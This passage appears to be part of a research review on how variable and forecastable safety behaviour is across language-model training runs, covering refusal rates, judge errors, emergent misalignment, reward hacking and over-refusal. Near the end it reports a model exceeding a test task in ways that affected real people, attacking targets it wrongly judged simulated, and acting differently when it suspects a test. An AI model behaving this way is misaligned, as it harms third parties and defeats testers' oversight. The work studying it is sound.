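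Howe's forecast used the internal signal described earlier, the strength of attention to the previous token. The ability typically appeared 975 steps after this signal crossed a threshold, so the forecast gave notice of about 15 percent of the run. Howe set the width of the forecast interval using 15 seeds and tested it on the other 15. The intervals were typically 300 steps wide, and all 15 contained the step at which the ability appeared. With so few seeds, the true success rate could be as low as about 80 percent. A rule based on the training loss ranked the seeds equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so it mostly detected a change already under way.

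Howe then publicly committed to the rule before training new networks. It succeeded for all ten seeds of a wider network and nine of ten with a new language. It was less reliable when the training recipe changed. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay between signal and ability, so Howe replaced the fixed delay with a ratio, in which the ability appears at about 1.19 times the step at which the signal appears. That version passed a test on five new seeds.

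False alarms were a more serious problem. Howe built a language in which attention to the previous token was useful in itself, and trained ten networks that could not learn to continue repeated sequences. The original signal gave a false alarm in all ten. Requiring a behavioural sign at the same time removed these false alarms, but Howe could only discover them by training networks designed to fail. A developer forecasting refusals would need a known internal precursor of refusal, and similar runs in which refusal never develops.

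Other tests forecast what a different run will do. *Meta Models* (2026) used checkpoint histories from 680 of the smaller *DataDecide* runs to predict the accuracy of larger models, without any scores from the runs being predicted. The average error was 1.6 percentage points with one prediction method and 3.4 with another. The one-billion-parameter targets had three seeds per recipe, so the test included some variation between runs, but it covered only accuracy on knowledge tests.

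*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) predicted which problems a new reinforcement-learning run would improve on. A checkpoint from a different run of the same pretrained model usually predicted this better than any measurement of the pretrained model itself. But the typical correlation between two runs' gains on individual problems was only 0.50 for one pretrained model and 0.33 for another, so one run's gains explain about a quarter of the variation in the other's for the first model and a tenth for the second.

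### Forecasting safety-relevant behaviour

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, review the use of internal measurements for safety. They find that nearly all evidence for early warnings is retrospective, meaning that researchers identify a signal in a finished run and then look for it in the saved checkpoints. They call prospective forecasting of safety-relevant changes underdeveloped, and cite the failed Pythia runs as a reason for caution about forecasts from a single run.

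The closest examples in their review forecast something else. Abahana and colleagues predicted reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward while the real quality of its answers falls, from measurements taken during post-training. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, their method would give the first a higher risk score 82 percent of the time. Jones and colleagues extrapolated rare harmful behaviour from a small sample of queries to sets up to a thousand times larger. They forecast what a finished model will do at greater scale, without using training checkpoints.

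*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicts whether fine-tuning will make a model misbehave broadly, using only the fine-tuning data. Its experiments cover supervised fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples, and it leaves forecasts from early pretraining checkpoints to future work. In reinforcement learning, Feng and colleagues continued training several times from the same midpoint and found that the resulting models could still differ in how readily they reported their own failures. Even a perfect measurement at that midpoint could not have fully predicted the outcome.

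Neither Barez and colleagues nor Biderman, Khan and colleagues describe a forecast of refusal, deception or similar behaviour made from pretraining checkpoints and scored across several seeds. Memorisation is the closest case because it is a privacy risk, but the 2023 study had only one run of each model.

A proper test would need a second baseline besides persistence: the average final score of other seeds. This can be hard to beat. In the worked example, the line fitted to the first half of the developer's run gave a forecast with an SD of 3.8 points. If she had instead averaged the final scores of nine other finished runs, her forecast would also have had an SD of 3.8 points, given lasting deviations of 3 points and scatter of 2 points in each final score. Her own curve would give the better forecast only later, with an SD of 2.4 points after 80 percent of the run.

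## Refusal behaviour across pretraining runs of the same recipe

The average result of other finished runs is a good forecast of a run's refusal behaviour only if runs of the same recipe end up refusing in similar ways. Chang and colleagues measured how similar they are by comparing models from separate pretraining runs, all given the same safety training. Earlier safety studies had instead varied the fine-tuning seed, the sampling of answers or the last stretch of a run's data.

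Chang and colleagues started from the complete one-billion-parameter runs of Magnusson and colleagues, three for each of 25 recipes that differed only in their text. One seed set both the initial weights and the data order of each run. Chang and colleagues post-trained each of the 75 models twice, producing 150 models. Each round consisted of supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization, and the two rounds differed only in the order of the training examples, set by a post-training seed.

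### Measuring agreement between two models

Each model answered 3,212 harmful requests 20 times each. The requests came from public tests of how well refusals hold up under pressure. Another language model, WildGuard, judged whether each answer was a refusal. A model's refusal rate for a request is the share of its 20 answers that were refusals. To compare two models, Chang and colleagues correlated their refusal rates across all the requests. A high correlation means that the two models tend to refuse the same requests.

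A single answer per request would have been a poor basis for this comparison. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that 19.4 percent of refusal decisions flipped between repeated answers at the temperature used here. Even with 20 answers, the measured refusal rate has an SD of 11 percentage points if a model refuses a request half the time. Because of this noise, even two identical models would have a measured correlation below 1.

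The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this problem in 1904:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρₐ × ρ_b)

Here r is the measured correlation, and ρₐ and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two models' refusal rates. Reliability is the share of the variance in a model's measured rates that reflects real differences between requests; the rest is sampling noise. Independent noise increases the variance of each model's rates but leaves the covariance between the models unchanged, so it pulls the measured correlation toward zero. Dividing r by √(ρₐρ_b) corrects for this.

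To estimate a model's reliability, Chang and colleagues split its 20 answers into two sets of ten and correlated the refusal rates from the two sets. Ten answers are noisier than 20, so they adjusted this correlation, h, with the Spearman–Brown formula:

ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

If the two halves have a correlation of 0.896, the reliability of all 20 answers is 0.945, a typical value in this study. In a first batch of twelve models, those that shared a pretraining run had a measured correlation of 0.930, which the correction raised to 0.984. For models from different runs of the same recipe, it raised the correlation from 0.767 to 0.811. The two kinds of pair therefore already differed before the correction.

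Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, warns that corrected correlations are not directly comparable with uncorrected ones and are no substitute for precise measurement. Chang and colleagues had a good check on their corrected correlations because they post-trained the twelve models a second time with the same seeds, changing only how the work was divided among processors. The correlation between the old and new versions was 0.945 as measured and 0.9999 after correction, very close to the 1 expected for models that should behave alike.

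### Which requests a model refuses

The table shows the results for all 150 models. The last column is based on the requests that one model failed to refuse at least 90% of the time, and shows the share of them that the other model also failed to refuse that often.

| What the two models share | Pairs | Average corrected correlation | Range over pairs | Frequent failures in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
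| The pretraining run | 75 | 0.984 | 0.966 to 0.994 | 75.0% |
| Only the recipe | 300 | 0.811 | 0.716 to 0.857 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 10,800 | 0.779 | 0.456 to 0.863 | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. The result contradicted Chang and colleagues' prediction that the recipe would matter at least as much as the run.

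One model's refusal rates explain about 97 percent of the variation in another's (R²) if the two share a pretraining run, 66 percent if they come from separate runs of the same recipe, and 61 percent if they come from different recipes. Any two of these models should agree somewhat, because they all learned from the same safety data and some requests are harder to refuse than others.

Most disagreements between runs were partial. Only 0.2 percent of comparisons between two runs of a recipe had one model that failed to refuse a request at least 90 percent of the time and another that failed at most 10 percent of the time. For models that shared a run, this happened once in 240,825 comparisons. Some of the smaller disagreements in the table's last column are also due to sampling noise, since a model close to the 90 percent threshold can fall on either side of it.

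The differences were still consistent enough to identify a run. Chang and colleagues took one post-trained model from each of the 75 runs and looked for the most similar model among those trained with the other post-training seed. The closest match came from the same run every time, and 98 percent of the time when they compared models on only 50 randomly chosen requests. When they tried to identify the recipe of a held-out run, they were right in 24 of 50 cases (48 percent), compared with 4 percent by guessing. The recipe influences which requests a model refuses, but much less than the run does.

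Averaging several finished runs would improve a forecast for the next run, but the improvement has a limit. If the differences between runs are independent, the average of two runs should have a correlation of about 0.85 with a third. With an unlimited number of runs, the correlation would approach the square root of 0.811, or 0.90. The remaining variation is specific to the new run, so averaging more runs would not help predict it.

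### How often a model refuses

Correlation does not measure differences in overall level. If one model refused every request exactly 10 percentage points more often than another, the correlation between their refusal rates would be 1. Chang and colleagues therefore analysed each model's average refusal rate separately, and found that the recipe affected this average much more than it affected which requests a model refused. The recipe accounted for 49 percent of the variance in average refusal rate between models, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the post-training seed for 19 percent.

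These shares are uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 12 to 70 percent for the recipe, 16 to 59 percent for the run and 11 to 37 percent for the post-training seed. They also changed with the judge and the type of request, as the next table shows. The table's figures are not adjusted for the judge's errors, so its first row differs slightly from the shares above.

| Requests and judge | Recipe | Pretraining run | Post-training seed |
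|---|---|---|---|
| The 3,212 harmful requests, WildGuard | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| The same requests, a second judge | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Plainly worded harmful requests, WildGuard | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| Harmless requests, WildGuard | 12% | 72% | 16% |

Runs of the same recipe differed considerably in how often they refused harmless requests. The results are clearest for these requests, where the intervals for the recipe and the run do not overlap. For harmful requests, it is unclear whether the recipe or the run matters more, because the answer depends on which model judges the responses.

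In percentage points, the average refusal rate had an SD of 3.5 between recipes, 2.7 between runs of a recipe and 2.1 between post-training seeds. The luck of sampling answers added only 0.15. If a developer trains n runs of a recipe and post-trains each one m times, the standard error of the recipe's average rate is

√(2.7²/n + 2.1²/(n × m))

An estimate from one model therefore has a standard error of about 3.4 points (Chang and colleagues report 3.44 from unrounded figures). Post-training the same pretraining run four times lowers this to 2.93, but using two pretraining runs, each post-trained once, lowers it further, to 2.43. Three such runs lower it to 1.99, and about twelve would be needed to reach 1 point.

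Extra post-training can't reduce the error below the 2.7 points that come from having only one pretraining run. It does use much less compute than another pretraining run, at about 30 processor-hours per model compared with about 745.

The SD of 2.7 points between runs is close to the 3 points assumed in the worked forecast, and it is better measured than the spread in gender bias among the MultiBERTs, which was measured on 60 occupations. On a single request, runs' rates varied around the recipe's average with an SD of roughly 14 points. Averaged over 3,212 independent requests, this variation alone would produce an SD of only about 0.25 points. Many of the requests are similar, but even if they were equivalent to only 300 independent ones, that SD would be 0.8 points. Most of the 2.7 points therefore reflects general differences between runs.

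Suppose the developer has one finished run and wants to forecast the next run's average refusal rate. Each run's rate varies around the recipe's average with an SD of about 3.44 points, so the forecast error has an SD of √2 × 3.44, or about 4.9 points. If the developer forecasts from the average of three finished runs instead, the error's SD falls to about 4.0 points.

The same problem affects comparisons between recipes. Chang and colleagues compared one model from each of two recipes and found that their order was the reverse of the order of the recipes' six-model averages 23.4 percent of the time. The order was reversed 45 percent of the time when the averages were less than 1 point apart, and 0.6 percent of the time when they were at least 8 points apart. The overall figure is probably a little low because each average included the model being compared.

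A decision accuracy of 76.6 percent is poor for full-size models. Magnusson and colleagues found that 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the order of one-billion-parameter models, ranked by average score on ten knowledge and reasoning tests, about 80 percent of the time. Small models were therefore slightly better at predicting which recipe would do well on those tests than full-size models were at showing which recipe refuses more.

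### Training again with the same seed

Chang and colleagues tested whether reusing the seed would avoid all this variation. They repeated one of the original runs twice on their own hardware, with the same data order and initial weights, and confirmed that all the initial weights matched the original's.

Ordinary rounding differences caused runs with the same seed to diverge. In short trial runs, the weights differed by a few millionths after the first step and by about 2 percent after 100 steps. By step 2,500 of 69,369, the first full rerun was 86 percent as far from the original as a run with a different seed would be, and by the end it was 94 percent as far.

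The models differed in behaviour as well as in weights, which matters because the branching experiments showed that distance between weights can be misleading. The original and the two reruns form three pairs of runs with the same seed. After identical post-training, the average correlation between their models was 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs of this recipe with different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a run. Reusing the seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between those last two figures.

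Even that small advantage may not come from the seed. The first rerun had a correlation of 0.839 with the original run, and 0.827 and 0.829 with the two runs that had other seeds. On harmless requests, models from same-seed runs had a correlation of 0.819, lower than the 0.851 for models from different seeds. The change of hardware does not explain the low agreement. The two reruns used the same type of processor and software, and their correlation of 0.851 was not clearly higher than the first rerun's correlation with the original run.

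Chang and colleagues also trained two partial reruns. One combined the initial weights of the first original run with the data order of the second, and the other did the reverse. The average correlation was 0.822 for runs that shared only their initial weights, 0.822 for runs that shared only their data order and 0.823 for runs that shared neither. With so few runs, the differences between these averages have standard errors of about 0.04 to 0.05, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from sharing either factor. But runs that shared one factor still agreed much less than models from the same run.

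These results fit the earlier finding that almost any disturbance at the start of training can produce most of the possible variation. When forecasting, a developer who restarts from scratch on ordinary hardware should therefore treat the result as a new run, even if she reuses the seed.

### Errors in the automatic judge

WildGuard often misclassified refusals as compliance. Two of the researchers labelled 383 answers from across the 150 models without seeing WildGuard's labels. After weighting the sample to represent the full set, they found that about 30 percent of the answers were non-refusals, compared with 55 percent according to WildGuard. The researchers confirmed only 53 percent of WildGuard's non-refusal labels, although it detected 98 percent of the real non-refusals. Adjusting for these errors raises the models' average refusal rate from 47 to 72 percent.

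Other judges have similar problems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automatic safety judges against 6,442 human-verified answers and found that the judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance on tests designed to break down refusals.

The adjustment roughly halves the rate of non-refusals, so it should also halve differences measured in points. The standard error for one model would then be closer to 1.8 points than 3.44. Differences between recipes would shrink by the same proportion, so comparisons between them would be no more reliable. The adjustment assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error on every model, but the audit had only about 16 answers per recipe, too few to check this.

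Judging errors could also have exaggerated the agreement between models from the same run, because such models often give nearly identical answers and the judge may repeat the same mistake on both. To test this, the two researchers labelled 1,200 answers themselves, three from each of four models for each of 100 requests. With these human labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.635 for models that shared a run and 0.479 for models that did not, a difference of 0.156 (95 percent interval 0.036 to 0.294).

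The judge's labels for the same answers gave a larger difference of 0.203. The excess of 0.047 could be due to chance, but its interval extends to 0.157, so the judge may have inflated the effect substantially. The human labels still support the main finding that models from the same run agree more, but they come from only two runs of one recipe and can't establish how large the effect is across all 25.

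### Different safety data and larger models

The finding that the pretraining run matters most depends on keeping the safety training fixed. Chang and colleagues repeated the post-training of three runs with different public safety data. Among these new models, those that shared a run again agreed more than those from different runs, by 0.178. But the correlation between models from the same run trained on different safety data was only 0.558. Changing the safety data therefore had a larger effect on which requests a model refused than changing the pretraining run did.

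The drop occurred mainly in test requests from one source. The correlation was 0.39 on 2,000 requests from a collection whose training examples had been part of the original safety data, and 0.82 on the other 1,212 requests. The safety data seem to have mattered most for test requests that closely resembled them.

This matters for the imagined developer because she gives her checkpoints only a brief post-training. If the finished model will learn from different safety data, her tests may poorly predict which requests it refuses, even if she tests the last pretraining checkpoint. The average refusal rate can change too. In these models, the share of answers that the judge counted as non-refusals fell from 49 to 25 percent with the new safety data.

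All the models also belong to one family, and none has more than a billion parameters. Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison for one recipe at smaller sizes. The gap in correlation between models from the same run and models from different runs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. They had expected the gap to shrink steadily with size. When they counted harmful answers instead of non-refusals, the gap grew from 0.064 to 0.165. The smaller models also refused so rarely that there was less variation to measure. These results show no clear trend to extrapolate to models hundreds of times larger, which might agree more closely or less closely.

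### Forecasting a run from its own checkpoints

This is the most direct evidence available for predicting another run of the same recipe, because it measures refusals after safety training in complete runs of many recipes. It suggests that a finished run predicts the next run's refusal rate fairly well, with an error of several percentage points, but predicts less reliably which requests the next run will refuse.

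The one-billion-parameter models all started post-training from the end of pretraining, so comparing them does not test whether a run's earlier checkpoints can predict its later behaviour. The correlation of 0.984 shows that, with fixed safety training, a model's state at the end of pretraining largely determines which requests it will refuse. The same correlation could arise whether that state was determined in the first tenth of the run or in the last hundredth. The branches in *Similar Models Learn Differently* showed that late changes can matter.

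Chang and colleagues measured the pretrained models before post-training and used the results to predict how each run's refusals would depart from the usual pattern. The forecast failed, with a score of 0.014 and an interval that included zero. Other measurements might work better, but for now a developer has to post-train a checkpoint to learn which requests it will refuse.

The missing experiment is to give the halfway checkpoints the same safety training as the finished models and compare the refusals of the two groups. It would not require new pretraining, because Magnusson and colleagues saved checkpoints throughout their runs. Post-training and testing one model took about 32 processor-hours, so doing this for one halfway checkpoint from each of the 75 runs would need about 2,400 processor-hours, a little more than three new pretraining runs would take.

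The baseline for a halfway checkpoint would be 0.811, the correlation with a finished model from another run. If the checkpoint did no better, a developer with a finished run of the same recipe would learn as much about individual requests from that run as from her partly trained model.

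## Fine-tuning seeds, repeated sampling and snapshots of released models

Post-training takes far less compute than pretraining, so several researchers have measured the effect of chance on safety by repeating only post-training. They fine-tune one pretrained model several times, with a new seed each time. These studies can't show how pretraining runs differ, but they are still relevant to the imagined developer. She briefly post-trains every checkpoint before testing it, so chance in that step affects every point on her curve.

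### Harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied how much a safety score changes for seemingly unimportant reasons. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and Alpaca, two public collections of everyday questions and answers with no safety-related questions. They trained each of the four combinations of model and dataset with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They then gave every checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and calculated a harmfulness score, the share of requests that the model fulfilled according to an automatic judge.

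Average harmfulness rose substantially in all four combinations, and further passes either raised it more or left it unchanged. The size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through Dolly, the score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

Fraser and colleagues tested every model at two temperatures to separate the effect of the seed from answer noise. At temperature zero there is no answer noise, so differences between the five models come from training. At 0.7 the differences come from both training and answer noise. To isolate answer noise, they also tested single models five times at 0.7, and the scores still varied enough to affect a researcher's conclusions. One fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user for making a xenophobic request, then wrote xenophobic abuse when it received the same request again.

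The gap between 0.73 and 0.82 seems to come from the tests at 0.7, so it combines the effects of seeds and answer noise. For a score near 0.78 on 440 requests, answer noise has an SD of at most 2 points. At that limit, noise alone would spread five scores over about 4.6 points on average, and the widest of 20 such spreads would be about 8 points. The observed gap is 9 points and is the widest of 20 (four combinations at five checkpoints). Actual answer noise should be below the limit, so the seeds probably did contribute, but this extreme case is weak evidence of how much a typical seed matters.

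Some of the study's conclusions depend on the seed more than others. The Llama models were more harmful on average at the higher temperature, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who used only one seed might have found them less harmful.

### Misalignment that appears with only one seed

A model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, sometimes gives hostile or dangerous answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for it in 12 open models, using two seeds for each. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

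The table shows how many points worse the insecure-code copy scored, for the five models with a statistically significant effect on at least one seed. An asterisk marks a significant result.

| Model | Parameters | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
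| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

A researcher who used only one seed could have reported either two affected models or five. But a result that is significant on one seed and not the other is weak evidence that the seeds differ. Llama's effect of 0.99 missed the threshold, while the smaller Qwen model's effect of 1.00 passed it easily, so Llama's scores must have been noisier. Seed 200 gave the larger effect in all five models. This may be chance, since even if the seeds didn't differ, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of one seed giving the larger effect in every model. It could also be that a seed puts the training examples in the same order for every model, in which case the five comparisons are not independent.

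The timing of the change matters more to a forecaster. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints throughout the 40 steps of fine-tuning and noted the last one with no significant misalignment. This was step 8 for DeepSeek-V3.1 with both seeds, but for Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who concluded from the first Qwen run that 24 steps were safe would have trained the second well past the point where misalignment appeared. Neither run showed a significant effect at step 12, so extending either curve from there would have predicted no problem.

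Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early, because the models had learned 93 percent of the coding task on average by the last safe checkpoint. But the ordinary test did not always detect misalignment in time. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the copy trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained, misaligned version.

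### Different schedules, similar outcomes

If fine-tuning can reach several solutions, changing the learning-rate schedule might produce a model that learns the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such a model by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using different schedules in which the learning rate fell smoothly, restarted, or rose and fell in cycles.

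They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest difference in score. A large difference might mean that the better run had found a different solution. The table gives the largest difference in harmlessness, on a scale of 0 to 100, for tests of different lengths.

| Number of questions | Harmfulness questions | General user questions |
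|---|---|---|
| 24 | 15.7 | 18.8 |
| 50 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| 200 | not tested | 4.1 |
| 320 | 2.1 | not tested |

The models answered every question 50 or 100 times, so repeated sampling left little noise in the scores. The large differences on 24 questions must come mostly from runs doing unusually well or badly on particular questions, which averages out over a longer test. Picking the largest difference among many pairs of runs exaggerates the effect further. A researcher with only the 24-question test could easily have reported an alternative outcome that did not exist.

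Training loss was a much better predictor. On the 320 harmfulness questions, its correlation with the harmlessness score was 0.75, so runs that had learned more from the bad advice were generally more harmful. This helps forecasting, since loss curves are smooth. But the search covered only one model and one dataset, and it varied schedules to find alternative solutions, not to measure how much ordinary seeds vary.

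### When the spread exceeds the average effect

Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers to related questions without being given the correct ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) reports tests of its effect on safety, done at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Africa and Mani first fine-tuned models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied one of seven forms of consistency training and measured the change in behaviour. The study has 602 runs, with five seeds for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters and one for models of 70 billion.

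Five of the seven methods generate new training examples. For these, the SD of the change was larger than the average change in all 20 combinations of method and misbehaviour. The largest average effect was on reward hacking, which one method reduced by 27.7 percentage points, with an SD of 28.6.

That SD pools five models with five seeds each, and seeds account for only a small part of it. Africa and Mani list reductions of 61.3, 44.7 and 36.7 points for three of the models. If these are averages over seeds, the other two models must have averaged an increase of about 2 points. Differences between models then account for more than four fifths of the variance. The SD between seeds of one model is at most about 13 points, which is still large but less than half the published SD.

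Because the effects varied so much, Africa and Mani counted how often consistency training reduced each kind of misbehaviour. Emergent misalignment fell in 72 percent of 160 runs. Sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's wrong answer, fell in only 25 percent of 174 runs. Their significance tests assume that all these runs are independent, but results from runs of the same model tend to be correlated, so the very small p-values overstate the evidence.

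The number of seeds matters most for the 70-billion-parameter results. Reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, although it had fallen in most runs of the smaller models. The ten runs covered two closely related models and five methods, with one seed for each combination. Africa and Mani, who call the result exploratory, suggest that the reversal could be an effect of size, but it could also be peculiar to those two models.

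### Refusing harmless requests

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering ordinary political questions. They ran three training recipes with the same two seeds and compared the results after each of 12 passes through the data. For each measure, the table shows the largest difference between the two seeds across the 35 available comparisons.

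| Measure | Number of requests | Largest difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous | 250 | 8.0 |
| Refusing harmless political requests | 1,539 | 6.5 |
| Refusing harmful political requests | 6,000 | 4.1 |
| Refusing harmful political requests paired with harmless ones | 1,539 | 3.1 |
| Unsafe answers on three general tests | 2,915 | 2.3 |

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, was the least stable behaviour. The 8-point difference amounts to 20 of 250 requests, and the small number of requests may explain much of it. If two models each refuse 70 percent of the requests, question and answer noise could give the difference between them an SD of up to 4 points. Noise is a weaker explanation for the largest difference on the 1,539 political requests, which was 6.5 points, because the SD there would be below 2 points. Chang and colleagues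 also found large differences in over-refusal, in their case between pretraining runs.

The ranking of the measures changed between checkpoints. After the last pass, refusal of harmful political requests showed the largest difference, 4.1 points, compared with 3.2 for the harmless requests that sound dangerous. A developer who checked stability only at the end would have worried about a different behaviour.

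Some effects of the training data were far larger than any of these differences. In one comparison, adding examples of harmless political questions cut the refusal rate on such questions from 32.9 to 4.2 percent. This drop of nearly 29 points is more than four times the largest difference between seeds on that measure, so two seeds give good reason to believe it. Two seeds are not enough, however, to rank recipes that differ by 3 or 4 points.

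### What two or three seeds can establish

López-Ávila and colleagues rightly describe their two seeds as a sensitivity check and do not claim to have estimated the variance. If scores are normally distributed, the true SD could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 32 times the SD measured from two seeds. With five seeds, as in the study by Fraser and colleagues, the range narrows to between 0.6 and 2.9 times.

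In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, then repeated the training twice, changing only the seed. Accuracy was 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent, an SD of 4.4 points (95 percent interval 2.3 to 27.7). The first and third runs differ by only 0.2 points, so comparing those two alone would have missed the variation. The difference between the best and worst seeds was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been trying to explain.

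They also calculated how many seeds each of two recipes would need for a 90 percent chance of detecting a true difference Δ, when the SD between seeds is σ:

n ≈ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]²

With an SD of 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points requires about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points requires about 40. Three seeds are too few to rule out a true SD twice as large, which would quadruple both seed counts.

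The amount of variation across the same three runs differed greatly between behaviours. The models omitted the requested final line in 10, 41 and 3 percent of answers, but all three reasoned almost entirely in Greek. The study did not measure safety, but it is further evidence that the variation in one behaviour is a poor guide to the variation in another.

As with pretraining runs, a handful of seeds can easily miss a cluster of failures, yet studies with three seeds are common. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), for example, repeats its experiments three times and reports the mean. A mean of 30 percent misaligned answers could come from three similar models, or from two that give no misaligned answers and one that gives them 90 percent of the time.

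### Snapshots of released models

Outside researchers usually can't retrain the most capable models, so they test the finished product or a snapshot, which is a saved version that the developer shares before release. For example, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested a snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 alongside other models.

Testers can repeat a test on one snapshot many times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and some safeguards off. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. The 95 percent Wilson interval for this rate is 11 to 35 percent. At the observed rate, a tester who made only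 five attempts would have had a 31 percent chance of seeing no such behaviour.

All 43 attempts used the same trained model, so their variation comes from sampling its actions and from what happened during each attempt, not from training.

Comparing two snapshots is harder than comparing two checkpoints of a documented run. If a model refuses 80 percent of harmful requests in the first snapshot and 90 percent in the second, the cause may be longer training or a change to the training data, the reward or the safeguards. Outsiders often can't tell which. There is no second run in which the developer changed only one of these, so the evidence is observational.

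Fraser and colleagues met this problem when they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service. The model became less harmful, although the same data had made the open models more harmful. They inferred that OpenAI had added safety measures, but couldn't see what these were or when they applied. Partway through the experiment, OpenAI also flagged their account and they had to drop ten questions, which changed the test.

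Published comparisons of successive releases can look like training curves, although each point is a separate model rather than a snapshot from one training run. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes such a series from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report published with the model. The share of audit transcripts in which awareness of being tested appeared to shape one of the model's choices was 32 percent for Claude Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. Extending the series to the next model would assume that Anthropic's recipes keep changing in the same direction.

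### When the model recognises the test

The evaluation awareness in that series is itself a source of forecast error. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This figure includes cases where the model considered the possibility but did not act on it, which helps explain why it is so much higher than the 43 percent in the system card. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the test no longer measures how it behaves with ordinary users.

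Suppose a model treats a share a of test requests as tests. Its measured refusal rate is then

measured rate = a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose also that the model refuses 98 percent of harmful requests when it suspects a test and 80 percent otherwise, and that neither rate changes during training. The only change is that the model gets better at recognising tests.

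| Share of requests treated as tests | Measured refusal rate | Refusal rate when it suspects nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.6% | 80% |
| 50% | 89.0% | 80% |
| 80% | 94.4% | 80% |
| 96% | 97.3% | 80% |

The measured rate rises smoothly by nearly 14 points, and a developer could forecast its final value accurately but still be wrong about how the model will behave in use. This error is systematic, so using more requests or answers would not remove it. More seeds would not remove it either if the model learns to recognise the test in every run.

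The example is hypothetical, and researchers disagree about how large the effect is in practice. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because of awareness of being tested. cheema argues that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

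A model that thinks nobody real is involved may behave worse, so the direction of the effect is not obvious. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

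How often a model mentions that it is being tested is an unreliable measure of how often it recognises tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI results in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The model recognised tests in 80 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the previous model, but it disclosed that awareness in 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with 11 percent. A plot of disclosures alone would have shown awareness falling, even though the ability to recognise tests had increased.
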